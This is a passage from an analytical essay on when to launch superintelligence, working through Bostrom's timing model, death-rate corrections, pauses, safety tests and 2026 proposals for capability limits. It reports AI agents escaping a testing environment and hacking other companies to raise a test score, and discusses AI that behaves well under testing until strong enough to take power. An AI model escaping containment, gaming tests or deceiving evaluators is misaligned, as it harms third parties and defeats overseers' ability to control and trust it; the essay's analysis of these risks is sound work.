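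Bostrom finds the same limit if life after launch keeps getting better rather than longer. Even an unlimited benefit doesn't justify launching at once if waiting reduces the risk quickly enough. If safety improves by 50% a year, even the prospect of immortality can't raise the threshold above 3.5%. So a transhumanist who argues that eternal life is worth any risk is wrong even on selfish grounds, unless they also believe that safety research is slow or that they will die soon.

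### Age

Bostrom says that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. His formula shows how much earlier if m₀ is 1 divided by the number of years a person has left. The figures below again assume a 50% risk today and 10% progress:

| Years left without superintelligence | Launch threshold | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | None |
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
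| 15 (a typical 70-year-old) | 38% | 2.5 years |
| 40 (the average person) | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 60 (a typical 20-year-old) | 13% | 12.7 years |

People with less than about nine years left to live should want superintelligence launched today, despite an even chance that it kills them, while everyone else should prefer to wait. A 70-year-old and their 20-year-old grandchild could agree on every fact and still want launch dates ten years apart.

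The best length of time to wait depends much more on a person's age than on how long they would live if AI went well, because the formula mainly compares how fast safety research reduces the risk with the person's yearly chance of dying. Research reduces the risk by 10% a year for everyone, but someone with ten years left has about a 10% chance of dying each year, so waiting gains them little.

### Checking the death rate

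Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for the years in which the decision matters. It implies about 205 million deaths a year among the world's 8.2 billion people, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8%.

People have about 40 years left on average, but they don't die at a constant rate. The world's population is fairly young, so few of those now alive will die in the next ten years and many more will die in the 2060s and 2070s. At a constant rate of 2.5% a year, 22% of them would die in the first ten years, but the true figure is probably under 10%. Assuming a constant rate therefore makes waiting look more harmful than it is.

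The recalculation below, which is not Bostrom's, starts the death rate at 0.76% and raises it by 3.7% of its value each year as today's population ages. This keeps average remaining life at 40 years. The threshold formula still holds, with m₀ as the death rate in the year of launch, so the threshold rises slowly over time. The threshold starts at 6.1% if safety improves by 10% a year.

| Risk today | Safety progress per year | Best wait and risk at launch, constant 2.5% | Best wait and risk at launch, rising from 0.76% |
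|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | None, 10% | 3.5 years, 7% |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months, 18.6% | 8.3 years, 8% |
| 50% | 1% | None, 50% | 7.5 years, 46% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years, 18.6% | 14.8 years, 10.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years, 3.4% | 5.4 years, 1.2% |

With the more realistic death rate, every wait is longer and every launch is safer. The biggest change is in the second row, where the risk is 20%, close to the estimates Hinton and Musk have given. People facing that risk should wait only eight months with Bostrom's death rate, but more than eight years with the more realistic one. The longer wait raises their life expectancy by about 7% compared with launching today. In the third row, where safety research is very slow, waiting 7.5 years raises life expectancy by only about 1%.

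A smooth rise is a simplification. The death rate of people now alive will probably rise more slowly at first and faster later, which would make the waits somewhat longer still.

The same correction applies to individuals. A 20-year-old American with 60 years left has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying this year, not one in sixty. With approximate American death rates, a 50% risk and 10% progress, the best wait is 25 to 30 years for a 20-year-old and six or seven years for a 70-year-old.

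These waits assume that people stop ageing on the day of the launch. If rejuvenation arrives ten years after the launch, the best wait drops to a little over 20 years for the 20-year-old and about three years for the 70-year-old. The 70-year-old's wait drops because a year's delay would then move treatment from age 80 to 81, when people are much more likely to die than at 70. In Bostrom's version with a constant death rate, a ten-year gap changes the best wait by only about a month.

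If the death rate is constant, rerunning the model each year does not postpone the launch forever, because the risk falls during the wait. At a 50% risk the model gives a wait of 9.4 years, and a year later the risk is 45% and the remaining wait is 8.4 years. One of Bostrom's readers had questioned whether the launch would ever happen, arguing that if the model gives a three-year delay today, it will give another three years when rerun next year, since it always considers the people then alive.

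With a realistic death rate, people alive today would want to launch AI after about 15 years, when they will be older and more impatient. By then, many of them will have died and been replaced by children, who can wait longer. If the world's death rate is still 0.76%, the people alive at that point will want to wait until the risk falls to 6.1%, which will be 20 years from now. The launch still happens, but five years later than today's people would choose. Bostrom has a similar worry about the people in charge. If they are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons for delay.

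### Waiting for humanity instead of a person

Binder's 2021 model is simpler than Bostrom's. It ignores individual lifespans and maximises the chance that humanity reaches a good future. Humanity fails if it dies out while waiting, for example in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, or if it launches a superintelligence that kills everyone. The best launch date is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a good launch equals the yearly risk that humanity dies out.

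If λ is the background risk of extinction per year, and the risk from AI falls exponentially as in Bostrom's model, Binder's launch threshold is λ/(λ + r). This is Bostrom's threshold for people with unlimited lifespans, with the risk of extinction in place of the death rate. The resemblance makes sense because humanity as a whole doesn't grow old.

Humanity should wait much longer than an average person would, because the yearly risk of extinction is much lower than the death rate. If the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year and safety work cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, humanity should wait until the AI risk falls to just under 1%. Starting from a 50% risk, that takes about 38 years, four times as long as the wait for Bostrom's average person. If the background risk were 1% a year, the threshold would be about 9% and the wait about 17 years.

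Binder's model never supports a permanent ban unless the background risk falls towards zero. A constant risk, however small, would eventually destroy humanity, so at some point even a poor chance of survival with superintelligence would be better than no chance without it. This assumes that only superintelligence can ever make humanity safe. Someone who expects better vaccines, working arms control or settlements on other planets could reject that assumption.

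### Two phases

In the model so far, safety improves at the same speed every year. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, because researchers can't yet study the system that matters. He therefore divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until somebody has an AI that they could launch as a superintelligence. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that moment and the launch.

During Phase 1, safety researchers work on weaker systems and have to guess which of their methods will still work on the final one. In Phase 2 they can run the real system under tight restrictions, look for ways it might fail and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid progress at first, then slower progress once researchers have solved the easier problems. In his examples the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five more years,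 and 2% a year after that.

Under this schedule, the first 1.3 years of the pause cut the risk by almost half. With ordinary progress of 5% a year, the same reduction would take nearly 13 years. The best pauses below are for scenarios with 5% progress in Phase 1 and in the five-year stretch of Phase 2. They include Bostrom's adjustments for impatience, risk aversion and a better quality of life after launch.

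| Length of Phase 1 | Best pause if risk is 20% today | If 50% | If 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | 4 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

The same pause lengths keep appearing because safety progress slows abruptly after 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years. People who think it worth waiting while the risk falls by 25% a year often stop waiting as soon as the rate drops to 5%. Nobody knows when these drops would come, or whether there would be any, so "1.3 years" is not a forecast. Most of the pauses are short but longer than zero, and this result is more useful than their exact lengths.

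A short pause can also leave a lot of risk. With a 50% risk today and five years of Phase 1, the risk is about 39% when the AI is ready and 20% after the 1.3-year pause. Under the model's assumption that further research would be slow, launching then is the best choice despite the remaining risk.

### Safety tests

People might learn during the pause that an AI is more or less dangerous than they feared. Bostrom models this possibility by supposing that nobody knows the true risk at the start of Phase 2. It could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, with each equally likely, so the average is 50%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time.

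The first test would come after about two months, when safety work has reduced the average risk from 50% to 40%. If the system passes, the estimated risk drops to about 24%, because safe systems pass more often than dangerous ones. If it fails, the estimate rises to about 64%. After this and every later test, the decision-makers choose whether to launch or keep working, following a rule based on the results instead of setting a launch date in advance.

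In the scenario with no Phase 1 and 5% progress in the later part of Phase 2, the average wait is 1.4 years if the true initial risk is 1%, and 8.9 years if it is 99%. Tests therefore make the biggest difference when a system is extremely dangerous. They are poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because systems at either level usually pass.

Testing can either lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. In that scenario, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in the later stretch is 10% a year, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the average risk, because people no longer spend years improving a system that keeps passing its tests. In both cases, testing makes people better off by Bostrom's measure, though by less than 4%.

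He points out that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on them. The tests also have to measure the right thing. In the model, a system with a 76% risk passes about a quarter of the time, only by luck, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a dangerous superintelligence to have learned to behave well in tests. If dangerous systems passed as often as safe ones, a pass would be no evidence of safety, and people who trusted it would launch too early.

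### Fast development, then a pause

Bostrom bases his advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth" on the two-phase model. A ship's captain might cross the open sea quickly but slow down near the dock, where a collision is most likely and careful steering helps most.

The second half of the advice follows easily from the model. If researchers learn most from the finished system, a year's pause once it is built is worth more than a year's delay now. The first half is less secure. When Bostrom allows the decision-maker to shorten Phase 1 as well, the best plan in the model is often to eliminate it. With a ten-year Phase 1, 5% progress and a 50% risk today, the best plan is to build the AI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years before the AI would otherwise have existed. Even with an 80% risk, the best plan is to launch 2.8 years before that date.

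Nobody could really compress ten years of development into none, and Bostrom says that the length of Phase 1 may be hard to change. The extreme case is still useful for testing the advice, which depends on whether the pause happens and on how fast people die while they wait. The life expectancies below are a check on Bostrom's advice and don't come from his paper. They count plain years of life, without his other adjustments, for a 50% risk today:

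| Annual death rate | Build now, then pause | Build in ten years, then pause | Build now, no pause | Build in ten years, no pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2.5% | 1,002 years | 900 years | 700 years | 773 years |
| Rising from 0.76% | 1,025 years | 1,072 years | 700 years | 904 years |

With Bostrom's death rate, building quickly is better only if the pause follows. If the pause is equally likely whether AI is built quickly or slowly, its chance must be above about 42% for speed to be the better choice. A company in a close race might well skip the pause. With the more realistic death rate, the slower plan is better even if the pause is certain. The best Phase 1 then lasts about nine years, so there is almost no reason to hurry.

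The result is different if the risk today is only 20%. With the realistic death rate, building now and then pausing gives 1,242 years, compared with 1,191 for building in ten years and then pausing. Without a pause, the plans are nearly equal, with 1,120 years for building now and 1,134 for waiting. Building now is therefore better if the chance of a pause is more than about one in five.

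## Whether slowing AI would make it safer in practice

Every calculation so far of how long to delay AI depends on the rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured. Bostrom tries a range of values. If the rate is close to zero, a delay would cause millions of deaths without making AI safer. Barnett expects roughly this outcome.

People who say that delay makes AI safer may think calendar time helps, because by 2036, say, governments will have passed better laws and the public will be used to AI. They may think research time helps, because safety researchers need years of work to learn how AI systems form their goals. Or they may agree with Bostrom that time with the finished system helps most.

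### What the time is for

Extra time alone is a weak reason to slow AI development. Chips will keep getting cheaper, so more groups could build a dangerous system in 2036 than today.

Allowing time for safety research is a better reason to slow AI, but a delay doesn't guarantee that the research gets done. Many safety researchers work for AI companies and experiment on their newest models. Suppose a year of full-scale research cuts the risk by 10%, but a pause costs the companies so much revenue that they halve the research. The risk then falls by only about 5% a year. With a 50% risk today and Bostrom's death rate, the best length of delay hardly changes (8.8 years instead of 9.4), but the risk at launch is 32% instead of 19%.

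A slowdown could also increase safety research if companies moved people from making models more capable to making them safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) similarly wants companies to improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, and he says they must use the extra time wisely. He still believes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. He knows that delays can be deadly, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

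Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, the rate of safety progress depends on what people do with the time, so researchers can't treat it as a known number in a formula. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

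Bostrom's claim about the finished system is plausible, since researchers can find faults in a real system that they would never have guessed from a weaker one. But they have to keep the system contained while they study it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. The agents had then hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

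In Bostrom's models, all of the risk comes at launch. But a superintelligence that could escape during testing would endanger people from the first day of the pause. The most useful pause may therefore begin a little earlier, while the system is still too weak to escape. Bostrom allows for this, because he imagines researchers raising the system's capabilities slowly during the pause and stopping to look for faults.

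### Learning from use

Barnett doubts that either abstract thinking or laboratory work makes a technology much safer. He argues that aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because large numbers of people used them, which exposed problems that engineers or doctors fixed in the next version. He sees the same pattern in AI, since chatbots have become better at doing what users want and at following their safety rules. On his view, a pause would mostly interrupt this process.

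He is largely right about the history, but aviation supports his argument less than he suggests. In 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight within three months of each other. The authorities grounded the fleet, and engineers put a Comet's body in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until metal fatigue tore it open. A redesigned Comet began carrying passengers in 1958. Flying the planes had revealed that something was wrong, but engineers needed a pause and a laboratory experiment to find the cause.

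Learning from accidents also requires survivors. A plane crash kills a few hundred people at most, so other people can learn from it. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to fix the next version.

Barnett could answer that smaller failures will come first. In the escape that OpenAI revealed in July, for example, nobody died and the company had a chance to improve its security. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

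The disagreement is about whether lessons from weak systems still apply to a superintelligence. A badly designed wing fails as soon as the load is too great, but an AI that wanted power might behave well until it was strong enough to take it, in which case years of good behaviour would prove very little. Barnett replies that this is only a logical possibility and that there is no evidence that current models are deceiving anyone. He may be right about current models, but they are too weak to gain much from deception, so their behaviour is poor evidence about systems strong enough to benefit from it.

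Even if Barnett is right that technologies become safer through use, that is a better argument for gradual progress than for acceleration. Replying to Barnett, the commenter titotal agreed that people adapt to a technology as it spreads, but pointed out that this is harder when change is very quick. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many AI tests rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. If companies replace each model before anyone understands its faults, they will learn less from wider use.

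### Barnett's two trades

Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. He says that nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would die during those ten years.

That figure is too high. At 62 million deaths a year, the total for a decade is 620 million, or perhaps 700 million as the population ages. Some of them will die in accidents that no medicine could prevent. But the correction doesn't affect his conclusion in either case. One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 82 million expected deaths among 8.2 billion people:

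| Length of delay | Cut in extinction risk | Deaths during the delay | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 points | 62 million | 820 million |
| 10 years | 1 point | 620 million | 82 million |
| 10 years | 10 points | 620 million | 820 million |

The last row, which is not one of Barnett's examples, describes a long delay that makes AI much safer. In that case, waiting is slightly better.

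By this count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. The threshold is lower if the launch is very dangerous, because some of the people who die while waiting would have died in the launch anyway. Barnett is so reluctant to wait because he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can't reduce it by more than one point, so they should refuse any delay of much more than a year, even if it would make AI perfectly safe.

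### How fast safety is improving

Researchers can use indexes like Epoch AI's to track how quickly AI is becoming more capable, but they have no such index for safety. The evidence on safety is scattered and mixed. Barnett points out that chatbots follow their safety rules better than they used to, but the escape in July showed that OpenAI couldn't reliably contain its own agents.

Developers sometimes find out why their systems misbehave. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Such a discovery is progress because a company can repair a faulty environment. It also suggests how much could go wrong, since a model might learn something unintended in any of them.

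None of this gives the yearly percentage that the timing formula requires, which is how quickly a single system becomes safer as people study it. Halving the rate at which a chatbot breaks its rules doesn't halve the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone, and nobody knows how to convert the first figure into the second. Counting incidents wouldn't help much either, since they could become more common only because the models are improving so fast, even if researchers are also learning more each month.

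The formula does give the slowest progress at which any delay is worthwhile. These figures use the more realistic death rate from the last section and assume that people live 1,400 years after a launch that goes well:

| Risk of catastrophe today | Safety progress needed per year |
|---|---|
| 2% | 29% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 0.6% |

Someone who puts the risk at 50% should want at least a short delay unless safety research is almost useless, while someone who puts it at 2% should want one only if a year of research removes more than a quarter of the risk. The unknown rate of safety progress matters most to people between these two, including those who share Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%. At 10%, they should launch now if safety improves by 4% a year but wait if it improves by 8%, and we can't distinguish between these rates with existing evidence.

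If AI agents do most of the safety research, a pause on AI could slow the research it was meant to help. This is a serious argument for Bostrom's advice to build quickly and pause later. But the same agents would also speed up work on capabilities. If they made both ten times faster, people now alive would benefit, because they would reach the same level of safety years sooner. But if capabilities sped up more, each new system would arrive with less safety work behind it. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear this, and that OpenAI admits it doesn't yet know how to let AI take over AI research safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

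### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some are political. Pausing too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. Badly written rules might create a lot of paperwork without making AI safer. Three of the others matter especially to people who hope to live for centuries.

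**Less careful developers might take the lead.** Suppose a careful company could launch today at a 20% risk, or pause for a year and cut the risk to 16%, while a careless rival's launch would carry a 40% risk. The pause would increase the overall risk if it gave the rival more than a one-in-six chance of launching first. Work could also move to secret projects, or to armed forces exempt from a ban, where Bostrom expects less openness and perhaps less competent safety work.

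This objection is strong against a long pause by one company, but much weaker if the pause also covers its rivals. Even slowing only the leading company may slow its rivals a little, because they learn from its products and published research.

**Hardware might build up.** If a pause stopped companies from training larger models but chip factories kept running, AI could improve very suddenly when the pause ended. If available computing power doubled every year, a company could use twice as much after a one-year pause and 32 times as much after a five-year pause. People would have no chance to get used to the systems in between. In the worst case that Bostrom describes, the pause lasts until someone can run a dangerous model on an ordinary home computer, and then no government can control it.

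Governments could reduce this danger by limiting chips as well, and by raising the limit in steps. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models. It is harder to stop people from thinking of better algorithms. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose covers this research too, but it is much harder for inspectors to detect than a data centre. The problem is therefore minor for a pause of a few months but serious for one of ten years.

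**A short pause might become permanent.** Each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may decide to wait a little longer, which Bostrom compares to standing beside cold water and putting off a swim. People now alive would lose the benefit altogether if the pause became permanent, and a fifty-year pause would be just as bad for most of those over 40.

Even a small chance that a pause never ends can cancel its value. Suppose a five-year pause would cut the risk from 20% to 12%, and about 4% of people would die in the meantime. Without a pause, a person has an 80% chance of benefiting. With a pause that ends on time, the chance is 0.88 × 0.96, or about 84%. If there is more than about a 5% chance that the pause never ends, the person would do better without it. But if the pause would cut the risk from 50% to 30%, the person should accept up to a 26% chance that it never ends.

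Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, because somebody will always want to go ahead. He worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over when to proceed. Lawmakers could make a pause expire unless they voted to renew it. Conditions for lifting a pause help only if somebody could meet them. Hinton and Bengio signed a call to ban superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which might not happen within the lifetime of anyone who is now 50.

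These replies conflict, because a pause that covers more of the careless developers leaves fewer people outside it who could end it.

### Who would do the pausing

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. The table summarises how they differ on the points that matter most here:

| Kind of pause | How long it could last | Who could keep working | Chance of becoming permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading company uses up its lead | Months | All its competitors | Very low |
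| One country imposes a moratorium | Years | Other countries, and perhaps its own armed forces | Moderate |
| Countries agree on a ban | Decades | Secret projects and countries that refuse to join | Highest |

A leading company can pause without any new law, and its pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, though he thinks the leader, whoever it is, is only a few months ahead. In his example of a two-phase wait, the first three or four months with the finished system cut the risk by about 30%, so a 50% risk falls to 35%. Only about 0.2% of people would die of other causes in that time. If safety work on the finished system goes this fast, even a short lead is valuable, and the company should use it for safety work instead of trying to extend it.

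In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI argues that careful companies will fall behind competitors unless everyone follows the same rules. Without shared rules, a company might pause once, but it is unlikely to do so every few months.

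A national moratorium lasts longer. Bostrom thinks officials who impose one for practical reasons are more likely to lift it than politicians who came to power through public anger at AI. He thinks it would be better in theory to allow any system that meets a safety standard, but doubts anyone could write the standard precisely enough. A moratorium that exempted narrow medical AI would cause fewer deaths than a full one, but would do little about foreign rivals.

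An international ban could include those rivals, but it would need inspections in many countries. OpenAI's leaders used to consider this unrealistic. *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, said that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Bostrom fears that such a regime could gradually become a world dictatorship, which would be especially bad for people who expected to live under it for a thousand years.

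He also describes a smaller agreement, under which the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period if their projects were equally advanced and close to building a dangerous system. Inspectors would check that the biggest data centres were idle. This seems the best option for someone who wants a long life and takes the risk seriously, because it stops the most likely rivals, leaves little time for hardware to build up and ends on a known date. Its main weakness is that the pause might end before researchers had solved anything.

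### The limits proposed in late 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed limits that would depend on results instead of dates. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which each company would adopt common limits on how capable its models could be and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. The main measure of capability would be perplexity, or pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, with lower scores being better.

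Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits they propose would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each one. Constantin notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

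Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but he sees three problems with using pretraining loss as a limit. One is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. 凤凰网科技 reports his figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

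He also thinks the measure is easy to cheat, because a company could train a model to have a worse loss without making it less capable. His third worry is that companies would do more reinforcement learning instead, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the time under a limit to find better training methods, which would build up just as hardware would. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to avoid monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

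OpenAI's history supports the first of his objections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have held back very little until late 2025.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity could slow AI down. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best models. The true figure could be from 35% to 75%, and he isn't sure that it applies to the leading companies. If it does, the limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so a superintelligence five years away would arrive in about ten. For a transhumanist, this delay is much less frightening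 than a ban, but the extra five years would help only if companies used them for safety.

If researchers make almost no progress on safety, Bostrom's model often favours an early launch, whereas OpenAI's proposed limit, which rises only when safety improves, would stay where it was, perhaps for ever. Altman and Brockman accept this, and write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. A healthy 20-year-old might agree with them, since ordinary medicine still has 60 years to cure ageing, but a 70-year-old who cared only about their own survival would have good reason to object.

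## What a very long or uploaded life is worth to the person who gets it

The 97% break-even risk follows from counting 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom questions this with a coin toss in which heads doubles a person's remaining life and tails kills them at once. Someone with 40 years left would get either 80 years or none, which averages 40. If heads also added a bonus year, the average would rise to 40.5, so a person who valued every year equally should take the bet, but Bostrom thinks few people would.

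Some people reason as if every year counted equally. In *How much should we value life?*, a programmer supposes a 10% chance of living for 100,000 years and counts it as 10,000 expected years. The risk of a fatal crash then makes driving cost the equivalent of about $25,000 a year instead of $250, and the programmer concludes that driving is probably not worth it.

### Diminishing returns

Ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. A standard formula for this is

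u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where x is the number of years, u(x) is their value to the person, and γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra years lose value. If γ is 0, every year counts the same. If γ is 0.5, a life has to be four times as long to be worth twice as much. The break-even risk becomes 1 − (40/1,400)^(1 − γ).

The table also gives the chance of winning that a person with each γ would want before betting their life to double it:

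| γ | Chance of winning they would want | Break-even risk if they gain 20 years | If they live 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 97% |
| 0.26 | 60% | 26% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 18% | 83% |
| 0.85 | 90% | 6% | 41% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 0.4% | 3.5% |

Bostrom takes a γ of 0.26 from health economics, where estimates run from about 0.15 to 0.35. This value hardly changes the result for a 1,400-year life. But a person with this γ would accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of doubling their remaining life, and most people would surely want much better odds. Since 1,400 years is just over five doublings of 40, small differences in how much people value one doubling become large differences in the break-even risk. Someone who would need a 99% chance of success to gamble on one doubling should refuse to launch at a 10% risk, even for 1,400 years.

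Diminishing returns reduce the value of a very long life much more than they change the best launch date. If γ, which sets how quickly returns diminish, is 0.5, a life of 1,400 years is worth about six times as much as one of 40, rather than 35 times. If launching today carries a 50% risk and safety improves by 10% a year, the same diminishing returns lengthen the best wait from 9.4 years to about 11.

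Bostrom's own version is biased slightly towards waiting, because he treats death in a failed launch as a risk each person faces but averages deaths during the wait into a somewhat shorter life for everyone. A cautious person should dislike both risks equally.

### An upper limit

With γ below 1, the value of a life rises more and more slowly as it gets longer, but without limit. A person with a γ of 0.5 should therefore accept a 99% chance of immediate death for a 1% chance of living 400,000 years. Anyone who finds this absurd may think that the value of a life has an upper limit, however long it lasts.

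Suppose that there is a maximum value further life could have for someone, that 40 more years would give them half of it, and that each additional 40 years adds half of what remains. Eighty years then gives three-quarters of the maximum, and 1,400 years gives practically all of it. The break-even risk is 50% for 1,400 years and would still be 50% for a million. The best wait in the example above becomes nearly 16 years.

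This person would bet on doubling their life at a 67% chance of winning, so they seem more willing to take risks than someone with a γ of 0.5. Yet their break-even risk for 1,400 years is only 50%, compared with 83% for the other person. Even an honest answer to the coin toss therefore doesn't settle how much risk someone should accept for a very long life, because that also depends on whether they would still care about their fifth century.

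Bostrom tested a formula with an upper limit and got broadly similar launch dates. But he set the limit so high that even a successful launch gives people only about a quarter of the maximum, so the limit could hardly have changed the dates much.

### Caring less about later years

Time discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Bostrom uses it to represent only impatience, because his model already counts the chance of dying before the benefit arrives. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% as much as this year. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 years at full weight and the 40 years about 18, so the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. If life after launch were twice as good, the break-even risk would be 72%.

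Impatience can favour either a later or an earlier launch. These waits come from Bostrom's formula, again for a 50% risk today and 10% progress:

| Quality of life after launch | No discounting | 3% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.4 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |

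If a successful launch only makes life longer, most of the benefit comes centuries later, so an impatient person gives it little weight and worries more about dying soon in a failed launch. If it also makes life much better, the benefit starts immediately, and the same person does not want to wait for it. At a 3% discount rate, impatience becomes a reason to launch sooner once life after launch is about a quarter better than life now.

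High discount rates are hard to reconcile with the hope of living for centuries. At 3% a year, everything after the first hundred years makes up less than 5% of the value of a 1,400-year life. Someone who really discounted the future at that rate would have little reason to care whether they lived 150 years or 1,500. But a patient in constant pain could reasonably want a better life soon without caring whether it was very long, and should therefore want an early launch.

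### Jones's "A.I. Dilemma"

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk is worth taking for the wealth AI could bring. In his first model, AI makes people 10% richer each year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, a figure he made up for illustration. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, and they should stop using the AI when it reaches ten, which is the 10% growth divided by the 1% risk.

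How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Jones calls this rate γ, the same symbol Bostrom uses for the declining value of extra years. If γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the AI has a 2% chance each year of killing everyone, they should never start, whether γ is 1 or 2.

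His second model has a single risk at the start, like a launch. Without AI, people become 2% richer each year and live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

| γ for money | 10% growth, same lifespan | Infinite wealth, same lifespan | 10% growth, lifespan of 200 years | Infinite wealth, lifespan of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
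| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 26% | 27% |

In the last two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money. Doubling the lifespan raises the acceptable risk to more than 25%. A longer life gives people more years to enjoy the money they have, and what they risk to get it is also years of life. Without discounting, living 200 years instead of 100 would justify a 50% risk. Jones's discounting lowers this to 25%, and the extra wealth adds a few percentage points.

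Replacing the 200 years in Jones's model with Bostrom's 1,400 gives an acceptable risk of about 50% when γ is 2 and growth is 10%. This is far below Bostrom's 97%, mainly because Jones discounts the future and starts from longer lives. Both models suggest that the transhumanist case for taking a large risk depends on whether AI would extend life. Someone who doubts that it would do so in time for them should demand a much safer launch, however rich AI might make them.

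Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He accepts that many people would disagree and set a lower limit. He leaves out safety research, but says it might be best to delay using the AI until the risk can fall no further.

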